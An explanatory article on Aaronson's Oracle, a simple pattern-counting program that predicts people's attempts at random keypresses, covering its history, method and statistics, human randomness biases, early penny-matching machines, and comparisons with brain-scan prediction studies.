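# Aaronson's Oracle: a program that predicts people's "random" keypresses

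## What is Aaronson's Oracle and how does it guess?

Aaronson's Oracle is a short computer program that guesses which of two keys a person will press next as they try to press them at random. It counts the patterns in the person's earlier presses and uses them to predict the next one. It usually guesses right about 70% of the time. It would be right 50% of the time if it were guessing fair coin flips. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote the program for a class at Berkeley in the early 2000s. It often comes up in discussions of free will because players feel that they are choosing each key freely.

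A player today will most likely find Aaronson's Oracle on a web page. Pearce, in *Aaronson Oracle*, asks visitors to press the left and right arrow keys randomly, as fast as they can. The page shows two lines labelled "Guess" and "Actual", along with the prediction rate, which is the percentage of presses the program has guessed correctly so far. The rate starts at 50%. Further down, a branching diagram shows the sequences the player has entered, with thicker lines for the more common ones, so a player who looks closely can read off the next guess before pressing the next key.

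### From a Berkeley class to the web

Everything on record about the original program comes from Aaronson's own later accounts. The fullest is *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a lecture on free will from "Quantum Computing Since Democritus", a course he taught at the University of Waterloo in Canada in autumn 2006. Aaronson was discussing Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a near-infallible forecaster of people's choices, when a student suggested that a limited amount of data would be enough to predict people very well most of the time. Aaronson agreed that this was probably true and described a simple program he had written at Berkeley. People typed "f" or "d", and the program predicted which they would type next. He said it was easy to get about 70% right, because most people don't know how to type randomly and even a very crude statistical model will pick up the patterns. He couldn't beat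 the program himself, though he knew exactly how it worked. When he challenged other people to try, it predicted between 70% and 80% of their keypresses correctly, until one student tried it and it was right exactly half the time.

He did not say which class this was. His curriculum vitae (Aaronson, 2024) dates his doctoral studies at Berkeley from 2000 to 2004 and lists only one course he taught there, "Physics, Philosophy, Pizza", with Allison Coates in spring 2002. This was probably the class, but nothing confirms it.

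The Waterloo lectures became a book of the same name in 2013, which includes the anecdote. In June of that year, Aaronson (2013) discussed the program again in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, a long essay in honour of Alan Turing's hundredth birthday, and compared it with experiments that predict choices from brain scans. In the essay, the keys are G and H, a typical player's string is GGGHGHHHHGHG, and the program guesses correctly about 70% of the time.

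The change of letters doesn't affect the method. The rates are a little harder to reconcile, because the lecture gives both "about 70%" and the higher range for the people he challenged, while the essay gives only the lower figure. Aaronson published no data from the class, including how many people played or how many keys each one pressed. Both accounts are from memory, the lecture at least two years after the event and the essay about a decade after. They support a rate of around 70%, but not a much more precise figure.

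The method became public in 2016, after Nick Merrill came across the anecdote in the book and emailed Aaronson to ask whether he remembered how the program worked. He did, and Merrill used the answer to build a web page that he called the "Aaronson Oracle". Aaronson announced the page in *Can computers become conscious?*, a blog post centered on his reply to the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, and invited readers to test their free will against it. Readers soon asked for changes, and Merrill made the page show a player's earlier presses beside the guesses for them. He also fixed what Aaronson called a "security flaw". James Lee had noticed that the last digit of the displayed percentage looked random, so a player could use it to choose keys that the program couldn't predict. The page now rounds the percentage to a whole number.

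Pearce's arrow-key version, which credits Merrill's, came next. Critical Web Design's *Randomness*, a lesson in which students play both versions before reading how either works, dates Pearce's to 2019. New versions still appear, such as Lib.rs' *aaronson-oracle* (2025), an 83-line program in the programming language Rust. Pearce's page gives a figure of "typically" around 70%, and The Magnet's *Take this online test*, a newsletter item that recommends the game, gives "often around 70%". These figures look more like repetitions of Aaronson's number than new measurements.

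### The counting rule

Merrill posts his code on the site GitHub under the user name elsehow, and it is there that elsehow (2016), in *aaronson-oracle*, quotes Aaronson's explanation. The basic program worked with 5-grams, runs of five consecutive presses. Two keys allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 different 5-grams, from fffff to ddddd. For each of them the program keeps two counts, one of the times that the player went on to press f and one of the times that the player went on to press d. To make a guess, it takes the last five keys (the context), looks up the two counts for that context, and picks the key with the higher one. After the press it adds one to the count for the key that the player actually chose. In outline:

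```
set count[context][key] = 0 for all 32 contexts and both keys

repeat:
    context = the last five keys
    if count[context][f] > count[context][d]:   guess = f
    elif count[context][d] > count[context][f]: guess = d
    else:                                       guess = a default key

    wait for the player to press a key
    if key == guess: hits = hits + 1
    presses = presses + 1
    count[context][key] = count[context][key] + 1
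```

Statisticians would call this a Markov model of order five, in which the odds of the next item depend only on the previous five. The model includes no psychology and no built-in assumptions about people's habits.

The string from Aaronson's essay is long enough to show the rule at work if the context shrinks from five keys to two. Reading GGGHGHHHHGHG from the left, the first two keys are GG, and G comes next. The second and third keys are also GG, and this time H comes next. Carrying on to the end of the string gives ten entries:

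| Context | Times G came next | Times H came next | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 1 | 1 | tie |
| GH | 2 | 1 | G |
| HG | 0 | 2 | H |
| HH | 1 | 2 | H |

The string ends in HG. The player has typed HG twice before and pressed H next both times, so the program guesses H.

The program looks less successful when the string is replayed press by press. Ten of the twelve presses had a two-key context before them. Four of those ten followed a context the player had not produced before, and one came when the counts were tied. For the other five, the counts favored one key, and the program would have guessed two correctly. Twelve presses are far too few for it to learn anything reliable.

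With the full five-key context, the program would have had no basis for a guess from the essay's string. The last five keys, HHGHG, do not occur earlier, and no other 5-gram occurs twice either. Aaronson told Merrill that there "might have been" enhancements to the basic program, including one that fell back on 4-grams and 3-grams while there was too little data for 5-grams. With that fallback, the program would try the last four keys, HGHG, which are also new, and then the last three, GHG. The player typed GHG once before, near the start, and followed it with H, so the program would again guess H, this time based on a single precedent.

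The other enhancement Aaronson mentioned was to start the program with 5-gram counts from previous players, in the hope that the next player would be fairly similar. If so, the program could guess well from the first few presses. Merrill's version includes neither enhancement, so the 70% to 80% rates reported from the Berkeley class may come from a somewhat better program than the ones now online.

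Aaronson did not say what his program guessed after a tie or a context it had never seen, and later programmers have made different choices. *Aaronson Oracle* (aglove2189, 2023), a short Python version with five-key contexts, guesses d in both cases. This seems to be partly an accident. The code has a condition apparently meant to produce f for a new context, but it tests whether the context's record is empty, and a new record already holds two zeros. A 2024 Python version by omaraflak, with four-key contexts, guesses f for a new context and, in a tie, whichever key it first recorded after that context. These defaults matter mostly in a person's early presses, when ties and new contexts are common. They make no difference if a coin flip picks the keys, because any guess is then right half the time.

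The length of the context matters more. Pearce's version looks up the last four keys, so it has 16 contexts, while Aaronson's has 32. Pearce's diagram shows 32 five-key sequences, but the fifth key in each is the one the program is trying to guess. A longer context can capture a longer habit, such as ending a run after exactly four identical keys, but it makes the program learn more slowly. After 200 presses, a five-key program has recorded 195 continuations, or about six per context if the player produced every context equally often. A four-key program would have about twelve per context. Real players produce some contexts more often than others, and the program learns fastest about the most frequent ones.

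| Version | Keys | Length of context | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, lecture | f, d | not given | about 70%; 70–80% for people he challenged |
| Aaronson, essay | G, H | four in his example | around 70% |
| elsehow (Merrill), from Aaronson's reply | f, d | five | none of its own |
| Pearce | left, right | four | typically around 70% |
| aglove2189 | f, d | five | none |
| omaraflak | f, j | four | none |

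A little algebra shows what a rate of 70% says about a player. Suppose that the player's habits are fixed, so that after context c the player presses f with some probability p(c). Once the counts have settled, the program guesses the likelier key and is right with probability p(c) or 1 − p(c), whichever is larger. Its long-run prediction rate is the average of these over all contexts, weighted by w(c), the share of presses that come after context c:

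rate = Σ w(c) × max( p(c), 1 − p(c) )

For a fair coin, every p(c) is one half and the rate is 50%. A player who leans 70 to 30 towards one key or the other after every context gives a rate of 70%, and so does a player who leans 90 to 10 in half of the presses and is random in the rest. The overall rate therefore doesn't show whether someone is mildly predictable all the time or highly predictable some of the time. No term in the average can be less than one half, so the formula never gives a rate below 50%. If a long run ends well below that, the player's habits were not fixed, possibly because the player was reacting to the guesses.

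### How to read a score

The chance level is 50 percent, the accuracy that any predictor, however clever, averages against fair and independent coin flips. Each guess uses only earlier flips, and the next flip does not depend on them, so every guess has an even chance of being right.

Even if the program averages 50% against a fair coin, its score in a short game can be well above or below that. The usual measure of this scatter is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one. A single guess at chance level has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the share of correct guesses in n presses has a variance of 0.25/n. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.5/√n. About 95% of games against a fair coin should finish within two standard errors of 50%.

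| Presses | Standard error | Where about 95% of coin-flip games end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 28% to 72% |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 36% to 64% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40% to 60% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 43% to 57% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% |

A score of 70% after 20 presses means little, because against a fair coin the program would get 14 or more guesses right in about one game out of seventeen. The same score after 200 presses is more than five standard errors above chance, and a coin would produce it less than once in ten million games. The version by aglove2189 doesn't show a percentage until the program has made ten guesses. This hides the largest early swings, but ten guesses are still far too few to conclude anything. It is also best to choose the number of presses beforehand, because the percentage fluctuates and a player who stops when pleased with the score will have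 picked one of its low points.

The displayed rate covers the whole game, including the opening stretch, when most contexts are new and the program is guessing more or less blindly. Suppose the program guesses 50% of the first 50 presses correctly and 75% of the rest. After 200 presses the screen will show about 69%, even though the program has been right 75% of the time for most of the game. A slowly rising score may only mean that the early blind guesses make up a smaller share of the total.

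This arithmetic is useful only if the program doesn't cheat. A page that read each key before making its "guess" could score close to 100% against anybody, and the player would have no easy way to tell. Choosing keys by flipping a coin would expose the cheating, because an honest program can't do better than chance against a coin for long. Merrill ran a similar test by feeding his program the output of a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates numbers by a fixed rule but produces results that pass for random. His notes don't include a score, but the test comes with the code, so anyone can repeat it. An honest version should finish inside the bands in the table above. The test doesn't measure how well the program predicts people's choices.

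Nuño, an early visitor to Merrill's page, reported under Aaronson's post that the program guessed correctly about 95% of the time, whether he chose the keys himself, flipped a coin, or followed a list from a random-number website, and that the score was still rising. Aaronson passed on Merrill's explanation that a previous version of the page had that bug and Nuño's browser had probably kept the old copy. Another reader, Sandro, suggested a simpler explanation. Nuño had written that he was using f and g, but the page used f and d, and Sandro had made the same mistake at first. If the page ignored every g, the program received only f's, which it would predict almost perfectly.

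## Why are people predictable, and can anyone beat the program?

The program can't do better than chance against a coin, so a 70% success rate must come from regularities in how people press keys. The best-documented one is alternation bias. A fair coin switches sides half the time, but people trying to imitate one usually switch more often. Aaronson mentioned "too many alternations" first when he explained why most people can't type randomly.

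### Habits in "random" sequences

The largest collection of such choices comes from physics. For *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), Abellán, Acín and colleagues recruited about 100,000 people to supply unpredictable settings for 13 quantum experiments through an online game. Players entered 0s and 1s while a program tried to predict each entry from the earlier ones, and they scored better if the program failed. Of their 97,347,490 choices, about 52.4% were 0, and neighboring choices differed 64% of the time. A program that always guessed a switch would therefore have been right about 64% of the time without learning anything about the individual player. That is more than two-thirds of the way from chance to Aaronson's 70%, even though these players had a reason to be unpredictable.

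Sequences like these also look random to people. *The role of the working memory storage component* reports that people consider series of coin tosses with 60% to 70% alternation more random than series with exactly 50%. The alternation rate in the physics game falls within that range.

People who switch keys often produce few long runs. If players had a 64% chance of switching after each press, about one run in 60 would reach five identical keys, compared with one in 16 for a coin. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) compare coin flips simulated by people and by language models. They list an aversion to long runs, over-alternation and a bias in the first flip among the standard human biases.

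Psychologists had found alternation bias long before anyone could collect this much data. Wagenaar (1972), in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, reviewed 15 experiments in which adults tried to produce random series without feedback. The experiments used 2 to 26 alternatives, series of 20 to 2,520 items, and 2 to 124 participants. Almost all found systematic departures from randomness, and most found too many alternations. The exception was a 1955 experiment by Ross, whose participants stamped X or O on cards and seemed to be good randomizers. Wagenaar suspected that the equipment had masked the bias, because reusing the same stamp was easier than reaching for the other one.

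Several of these experimenters found that people become less random as the number of alternatives grows, so two keys should be about the easiest case for being random. Some found that a faster pace made people less random, but one found the opposite, so it isn't clear that pressing "as fast as you can", as Pearce's page asks, makes a player easier to predict.

A player who knows about alternation bias can correct for it and still be predictable. For example, the sequence ffddffdd, repeated, switches exactly half the time. A program that looks back one key can't predict the next one, because f and d follow each key equally often. With a two-key context, the program soon gets every press right, since ff always leads to d, fd to d, dd to f and df to f. Similarly, participants in an experiment described in *LT^2C^2* (2013) switched 51% of the time on average but still produced some short patterns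 more often than others, possibly because they were making up for stretches of alternation with blocks of one symbol. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* points out that a model that looks back one press can represent alternation bias but can't account for the longer patterns in people's sequences, which is a good argument for Aaronson's five-key contexts.

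People repeat some patterns with slight variations. Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, had 20 healthy people produce two sequences of 300 numbers each and looked for the patterns they used most. To catch variations, they counted how many edits it takes to turn one pattern into another. Aaronson's program doesn't measure similarity, so it keeps separate counts for ffdfd and ffdff and can't use the counts for one to predict what follows the other.

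Researchers don't agree on why people are predictable. One possibility is that they misunderstand randomness and expect a short sequence to correct itself. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) tests theories of this kind on 29,375 strings of eight coin flips that people made up, with 50 strings each from 537 people in one experiment and 25 each from 101 people in another. The task is to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. One theory treats a person as drawing balls from an urn that holds equal numbers of heads and tails, without putting any back. With ten balls in the urn, the chance of heads falls from 1/2 to 4/9 after one head and to 2/7 after three in a row.

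People's expectations may also be reasonable for the short stretches they see. In three fair flips, two heads in a row appear in three of the eight possible outcomes, while a head followed by a tail appears in four. Both patterns have the same expected count, but HHH contains the first one twice, so its appearances fall in fewer outcomes. *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception* reports two experiments in which people's sequences looked very close to random when compared over short windows like this. Their overall pattern frequencies still differed markedly from a coin's, and Aaronson's program counts those frequencies.

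In other explanations, people are predictable because of how they produce a sequence. Wagenaar described theories based on short-term memory, attention and boredom, and found no decisive evidence for any of them. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, proposed that the mind produces random sequences the same way it estimates probabilities, by moving from one possibility to a nearby one. In two experiments, people showed the same flaws when the outcomes were not equally likely, or when they had only just learned how likely each one was. This supports the proposal over the older view that people produce randomness by suppressing their habits.

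### The machines of the 1950s

Bell Labs engineers David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, exploited these habits half a century before Aaronson's class. Each built a machine out of relays (electrically operated switches) to play matching pennies. In this game, two players each secretly pick one of two options. One player wins if the picks match, and the other wins if they differ. The machines won when the picks matched, so they had to predict the person's pick.

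*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes both designs. Hagelbarger's machine, SEER, distinguished eight situations, based on whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its pick, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation, a counter running from −3 to +3 tracked whether repeating or changing would have won, and the narrow range limited the influence of old plays. If SEER had won the last two times in a situation, it followed the counter. If it had won only one of the two, it followed the counter with 75% probability, and if it had lost both, it picked at random.

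SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). This is only 53.3%, but over so many plays it is more than six standard errors above chance.

Shannon's machine was simpler. His 1953 memo, quoted in Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023), defines eight similar situations from the player's side. For each one, the machine stored whether the player had repeated or changed their pick on the last two occasions. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise, it picked at random. Two bits per situation makes 16 bits of memory, the figure given in the South China Morning Post's review of a book by William Poundstone. The review also says the machine beat everyone who played it, but gives no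 scores.

The two inventors eventually connected their machines through a third one that acted as umpire. Over several thousand games, Shannon's machine beat the larger SEER by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software and played ten games of 200 plays, Shannon's machine won all ten, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. They then wrote a predictor that looks for the longest recent pattern with a useful precedent, much like Aaronson's program, which falls back to shorter contexts. It beat both older designs, also by about 113 to 87.

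SEER's 53% is not directly comparable with Aaronson's 70%, because SEER's opponents were trying to outwit it for points and it made some of its picks at random, which gave it no advantage on those plays. Tian and colleagues got a stronger result against people with a program that estimates how many steps ahead a player is reasoning and how that changes after a win or a loss. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers over 150 rounds each. If the games had been even, it would have beaten that many less than once in 200,000 attempts. The same volunteers also played against a program that picked at random, without knowing which was which, and those games came out close to even.

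### What a 70% rate leaves unpredicted

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin flip. If a player presses one key with probability p, the uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose 70% is the best rate any program could reach from the context. If the player leans 70 to 30 on every press, each press carries H(0.7), or about 0.88 bits, of uncertainty. At the other extreme, the player is completely predictable on 40% of presses and completely random on the other 60%. The program still gets 70% right, all of the first group and half of the second, but the average uncertainty is only 0.6 bits per press. Every other mixture falls between these two, so a game of 200 presses would contain as much uncertainty as 120 to 176 coin flips. With a steady 70% chance on each guess, the program would get ten in a row right about once in 35 attempts.

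The figures are correct only if 70% is the highest accuracy a predictor can reach. If a longer context or a better model could predict the player more accurately, less uncertainty would remain.

### Ways to beat the program

The simplest way to beat the program is to flip a coin for each key, which holds its accuracy to 50% on average. Memorized random digits work just as well if the player presses f for odd digits and d for even ones. The list has to be long, though, because a player who keeps repeating the same 20 digits gives the program a pattern to learn.

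It is possible to do much better than 50%. A player can run a second copy of the program, feed it the same presses, and always press the key that it doesn't guess. Take a version that looks back only one key and guesses G when the counts are tied or there is no context. The sequence HHGHHGG defeats all seven of its guesses:

| Press | Context | Times G came next | Times H came next | Guess | Key pressed |
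|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | – | G | H |
| 2 | H | 0 | 0 | G | H |
| 3 | H | 0 | 1 | H | G |
| 4 | G | 0 | 0 | G | H |
| 5 | H | 1 | 1 | G | H |
| 6 | H | 1 | 2 | H | G |
| 7 | G | 0 | 1 | H | G |

The method works against every deterministic predictor, meaning one that always makes the same guess after the same presses. Each key in the sequence, including the first, is the opposite of the one the predictor would guess at that point. Aaronson accepted the same point about the Predictor in Newcomb's problem when a student raised it. He said that someone with a copy of the Predictor's computer could defeat it, but the person choosing the boxes doesn't have one.

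Even an ideal predictor has a sequence that defeats it. In an appendix to his essay, Aaronson considers a "universal" predictor that begins with every program that could be generating a sequence of bits. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of the program's length, then uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the programs that fit the bits seen so far. Every program has some weight from the start, so if one of them is producing the sequence, the predictor does almost as well in the long run as if it had known that program all along. The sequence that defeats this predictor has a 0 wherever the predictor rates 1 as more likely, and a 1 everywhere else. No program can generate this sequence, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A more powerful predictor could predict it perfectly, but the same construction gives a new sequence that defeats that predictor,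 and so on without end.

Aaronson is more concerned with how long the universal predictor may need to learn than with uncomputable sequences, which he doesn't suggest people produce. The predictor can make about as many serious mistakes as Q has bits, and it can never be sure that it has found Q. If it takes 10¹⁴ bits to describe a person's brain, that is about 40,000 bits for every second of an 80-year life. Aaronson's keypress program gets useful results within a few hundred presses because it has much less to learn, only which key is more likely after each of 32 contexts.

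When both sides have limited computing power, either can have the advantage. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* considers predictors and evaders that work within the same time limits. Some predictor can learn to predict all of those evaders, and some evader can learn to escape all of those predictors, so Hibbard describes the contest as an arms race in computing resources.

A player who pushes the program's accuracy far below 50% is also predictable, because a second program can reverse the first one's guesses. If Aaronson's program is right only 30% of the time, the reversed version is right 70% of the time. If the player always does the opposite of what Aaronson's program predicts, the reversed version is always right. Neither program can do much better than chance against a player who keeps the accuracy near 50%.

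Random picks make a predictor harder to exploit. When Shannon's machine was following a pattern, a player who kept track of its 16 bits could win by doing the opposite of what it predicted. That would break the pattern, so the machine's next pick in the same situation would be random. Repeating the new choice would then set up another certain win. The player would alternate between certain wins and even chances, winning 75% of the time, compared with 100% against Aaronson's program.

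Doing this without a computer is harder. Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) reports that Shannon was the only person tested who could beat his machine. Aaronson did not beat his own program, perhaps partly because the basic version keeps 64 counts, which a player would have to update mentally between presses.

### The student who scored 50%

Aaronson's program predicted one student's presses exactly half the time, and he said that he "just used his free will". Luck is a more ordinary explanation, and the first to check. If the program had a 70% chance of guessing each of a player's presses, it would still get half or fewer right in about 5% of 20-press games. In a class of 30 such players, there would be a 77% chance of at least one score that low. In a game of 100 presses, the chance for a single player falls to about one in 45,000, so luck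 would not plausibly explain such a score for someone that predictable.

But some people are less predictable than others. Against a player it could predict 55% of the time, the program would guess 50 or fewer of 100 presses correctly in about 18% of games. The student may have been somewhat less predictable than his classmates and somewhat lucky. The word "exactly" adds little, because even against a fair coin the program would guess exactly 50 of 100 correctly in only about 8% of games.

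The student may also have used a method he didn't mention, such as memorized digits or the letters of a familiar text. Aaronson's account doesn't rule this out, and the student's answer could have been a joke.

The student may also have had real skill. Neuringer's *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* reviews evidence that people and animals can learn to vary their behavior when rewarded for it, sometimes until it is nearly random. A displayed prediction rate could provide similar feedback. But players in the physics game also had a score that depended on being unpredictable, and as a group they still switched 64% of the time, so if the student had this skill, it was probably unusual.

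Players' online reports don't help much in deciding between these explanations, because people choose which scores to post. Aaronson would have learned more from a second, longer game. Over 1,000 presses, a player who had been lucky would drift back towards their usual rate, and most memorized lists would run out. A player who could choose at random would probably stay close to 50%.

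## How does it compare with predicting choices from brain scans?

Aaronson's 2013 essay explores the idea that outside observers might be unable to predict what people will do, or even to give reliable probabilities for it. One objection is that neuroscientists seem to have already predicted people's choices from brain activity that begins before people know they have decided. Aaronson responded by comparing his keypress program with the two best-known experiments of this kind.

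### Libet's wrist movements

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) studied the readiness potential, a slow negative shift in scalp voltage that begins before a voluntary movement. Their timing results come from five college students. Each student watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds, waited for at least one full turn, and then flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

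The researchers averaged the voltage over 40 movements at a time. When the students reported no planning, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Awareness came about 200 milliseconds before the muscle activity, so the brain had already been preparing for about 350 milliseconds. When the students had planned some of the movements, the potential began about a second before the muscle became active.

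The students had only one movement to make, so the experiment didn't test whether brain activity can predict which of two options a person will choose. The researchers also couldn't predict individual movements, because they had only the averages.

Aaronson also pointed out, as Libet himself acknowledged, that nobody knew how often a readiness potential formed without a movement following it. Libet explained in *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999) that the muscle's electrical signal triggered the recording, so the computer stored nothing when a student suppressed an urge to move. In a separate experiment, a large readiness potential still appeared when people prepared to move at a set time and then called it off, so a readiness potential isn't always followed by a movement.

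### Soon's two buttons

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) had people lie in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and watch letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, subjects pressed a button with their left or right index finger, whichever they chose, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. The presses came 21.6 seconds into each trial on average, and subjects dated 88.6% of their decisions to the last second before the press.

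The researchers trained a program to tell left choices from right choices by the local pattern of activity in each brain region. Two regions, one at the front of the brain and one further back in the parietal cortex, held information about the choice before the subject reported making it. The frontal region held it seven seconds before the decision. Blood oxygen lags behind nerve activity, so the researchers estimated that the true lead was up to ten seconds. Overall activity in these regions did not rise, and only the pattern differed between left and right.

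The accuracy was about 60%. Aaronson gives the lead time as "four or more seconds", which is more cautious than the paper.

### Why 60% did not impress Aaronson

Aaronson did not dispute these results, but he argued that beating chance is too weak a test because everyone already knew that people are somewhat predictable. If they weren't, advertisers and salespeople would have nothing to exploit, and it would make no sense to say that someone has a stable character. He wanted to know whether a scanner could predict people better than his grandmother or an experienced cold-reader, a performer who guesses facts about strangers from small cues.

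For Aaronson, the threat to free will depends on how accurate a prediction is and how far ahead it is made. A machine that predicted decisions would be unsettling at 99% accuracy but not at 51%. A minute is long enough for a deliberate choice, while a tenth of a second is long enough only for a reflex. He admitted that his intuition was less clear for times around one second. In an appendix, he combined accuracy and lead time with the time needed to collect data. To him, a predictor that needed 20 years of observation to forecast the next five seconds would still seem compatible with freedom.

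Aaronson's program predicted about 70% of keypresses correctly using crude pattern-matching and no scanner, compared with 60% for brain scans. If every guess has the same chance of being right, 60% accuracy removes only 0.03 bits of uncertainty per press, while 70% removes 0.12 bits, about four times as much.

Aaronson had given such experiments more weight in his 2006 lecture. He described work from the 1980s in which researchers used electrodes to tell which of two buttons a person would press, about 200 milliseconds before the person was aware of choosing. If he meant Libet's experiment, he misremembered it, since Libet's students didn't choose between buttons and the 200 milliseconds fell between awareness and movement. Aaronson concluded that some choices are "less free than they feel to us", or at least that whatever determines them acts earlier than it seems. He also said he would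 accept that he had no free will if, after he made a choice, someone showed him a card on which they had already predicted it. He said neuroscience came close to this for certain decisions.

By 2013 he thought neuroscience was nowhere near showing that a brain is as predictable as a digital computer. That is a higher standard than the card, so the two statements don't contradict each other. But his emphasis had shifted from the signal coming before awareness, in the lecture, to how good a prediction it allowed, in the essay.

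### Is it a fair comparison?

The 70% and the 60% come from very different tasks. Players of the oracle press keys in quick succession and try to be random. Soon's subjects pressed a button a few times a minute at most, and were told to relax and follow an urge, not to fool a predictor. The difference in what people were trying to do may be smaller than it looks. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) points out that experiments on spontaneous movement ask people, explicitly or implicitly, to avoid being predictable or rhythmic. Some subjects may worry about being spontaneous enough, much as a player worries about being random enough.

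A program that uses only past presses can guess the next one as soon as the last is over. In Soon's experiment, that would be more than 20 seconds before the next press, well ahead of the prediction from the scan. A long lead time doesn't show, on its own, that the subject had already decided, because the program could guess that early from habit alone.

Soon and colleagues also claimed that the early brain activity was part of the process that produced the choice. Predicting choices from past presses can't support or refute that claim, however accurate the predictions are. Aaronson's argument is strong against the idea that 60% accuracy makes people predictable in any worrying sense, but weaker against the idea that decisions begin before people are aware of them. That could be true even if predictions from the scans were right only 55% of the time.

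But the claim about early activity fails if the scanner was only picking up traces of the previous press. People tend to switch, so a trace of "left" would help to predict "right", and the prediction would be based on past presses, as the oracle's is. Soon and colleagues said they had ruled this out. According to Aaronson's footnote 22, they relied partly on the long delay between trials and partly on the finding that longer runs of the same button became exponentially rarer, as they would with independent random choices.

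The second check is weak. If a person switches with probability s after every press, the share of runs that are exactly N presses long is s(1 − s)^(N−1), which falls exponentially with N for any fixed s, even one far from a half. A habitual switcher's run lengths differ from a coin's only in how fast this share falls.

### Scans against past presses

In the same footnote, Aaronson asked for a test directly comparing scans with carefully designed programs that use only the earlier presses. Lages and Jaworska had already provided part of the answer in *How Predictable are “Spontaneous Decisions” and “Hidden Intentions”?* (2012). They repeated Soon's task with 20 Glasgow students and no scanner. Each student made 32 presses, and the researchers used a standard learning program to try to predict each press from the one before it.

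Soon and colleagues had kept only 12 of 36 candidates, those who pressed both buttons about equally often. When Lages and Jaworska applied the same rule, 12 of their students remained, and the program predicted their presses with 61.6% accuracy, about the same as the brain scans. Individual results ranged from 27% to 82%, which is unsurprising with so few presses each. Across all 19 students with usable data (the twentieth had pressed one button 31 times out of 32), the average fell to 55.4%, not significantly better than chance. The selection rule may have raised the average for the 12 students, because people who switch a lot tend to end up with balanced totals.

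Lages and Jaworska also explained how a trace of the previous press could have entered the scan results. Soon's team had analyzed equal numbers of left and right presses, but this does not balance the presses that came before them. If someone favors the right button, both left and right presses will more often follow a right press, so a right press is usually a repeat and a left press is usually a switch. A program could then learn to tell repeats from switches and appear to have found the choice itself. Lages and Jaworska recommended analyzing equal numbers of all four pairs: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. They also said their results were not enough to dismiss the scan findings.

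Soon's group responded by analysing its own subjects' button presses. Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks*, used nearly the same rule as Aaronson's program, but looked only at the previous press. They counted which button followed each press in some of a subject's runs, then used those counts to predict the presses in another run. The rule was right 64% of the time on average, slightly more often than predictions from brain scans of the same 12 people. Those people switched buttons on 64.7% of presses, almost the same rate as the players in the online physics game, even though they paused for 20 seconds or more between presses.

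They did the same for a second scanning experiment, in which people chose whether to add or subtract two numbers. Lages and Jaworska had also repeated an earlier version of that task.

| Task | People | Predicted from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right button (Soon and colleagues, 2008) | 12 | scan | about 60% |
| The same presses (Allefeld and colleagues) | 12 | previous press | 64% |
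| Left or right button, repeated (Lages and Jaworska) | 12 selected | previous press | 61.6% |
| Left or right button, repeated (Lages and Jaworska) | 19 | previous press | 55.4% |
| Add or subtract, Soon's group, 2013 | 17 | scan | about 60% |
| The same choices (Allefeld and colleagues) | 17 | previous choice | 62% |
| Add or subtract, Haynes's group, 2007 | 8 | scan | 71% and 61% in two regions |
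| Add or subtract, repeated (Lages and Jaworska) | 11 | previous choice | 64.1% |

In most of these comparisons, the previous choice alone predicted the next one at least as well as the scan did. A longer context might have helped a little, since most subjects' choices were best described using the previous two. Aaronson's full program would have done poorly, because a run in the scanner lasted only about ten choices, and just five of those had a complete five-key context.

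Allefeld and colleagues warned against comparing the two kinds of accuracy directly, and their warning also applies to Aaronson's comparison. The scan analysis combined all the left presses in a run into one estimate of brain activity, did the same for the right presses, and classified those estimates rather than single presses. Combining trials reduces noise, so the accuracy for a single press would probably have been below 60%.

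### Was the scanner reading the previous press?

The dispute continued in two short papers. In *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013) criticized the run-length check. In the add-or-subtract experiment, an exponential curve with two adjustable parameters fitted the run lengths almost perfectly, but the one-parameter curve that random choices should follow fitted much less well and predicted too few short runs. They asked researchers to compare the accuracy of predictions from scans with that of predictions from past choices alone, instead of with 50%. They also supplied a program that, like the oracle, let readers test how predictable their own free choices were.

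In reply, *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) reports a more direct test. If the early signal were left over from the previous press, it should identify that press better than the next one. The researchers reran their analysis with the labels shifted back by one trial and found no information about the previous choice in any of the regions. When they combined the regions, the signals predicted the next choice significantly better than the previous one.

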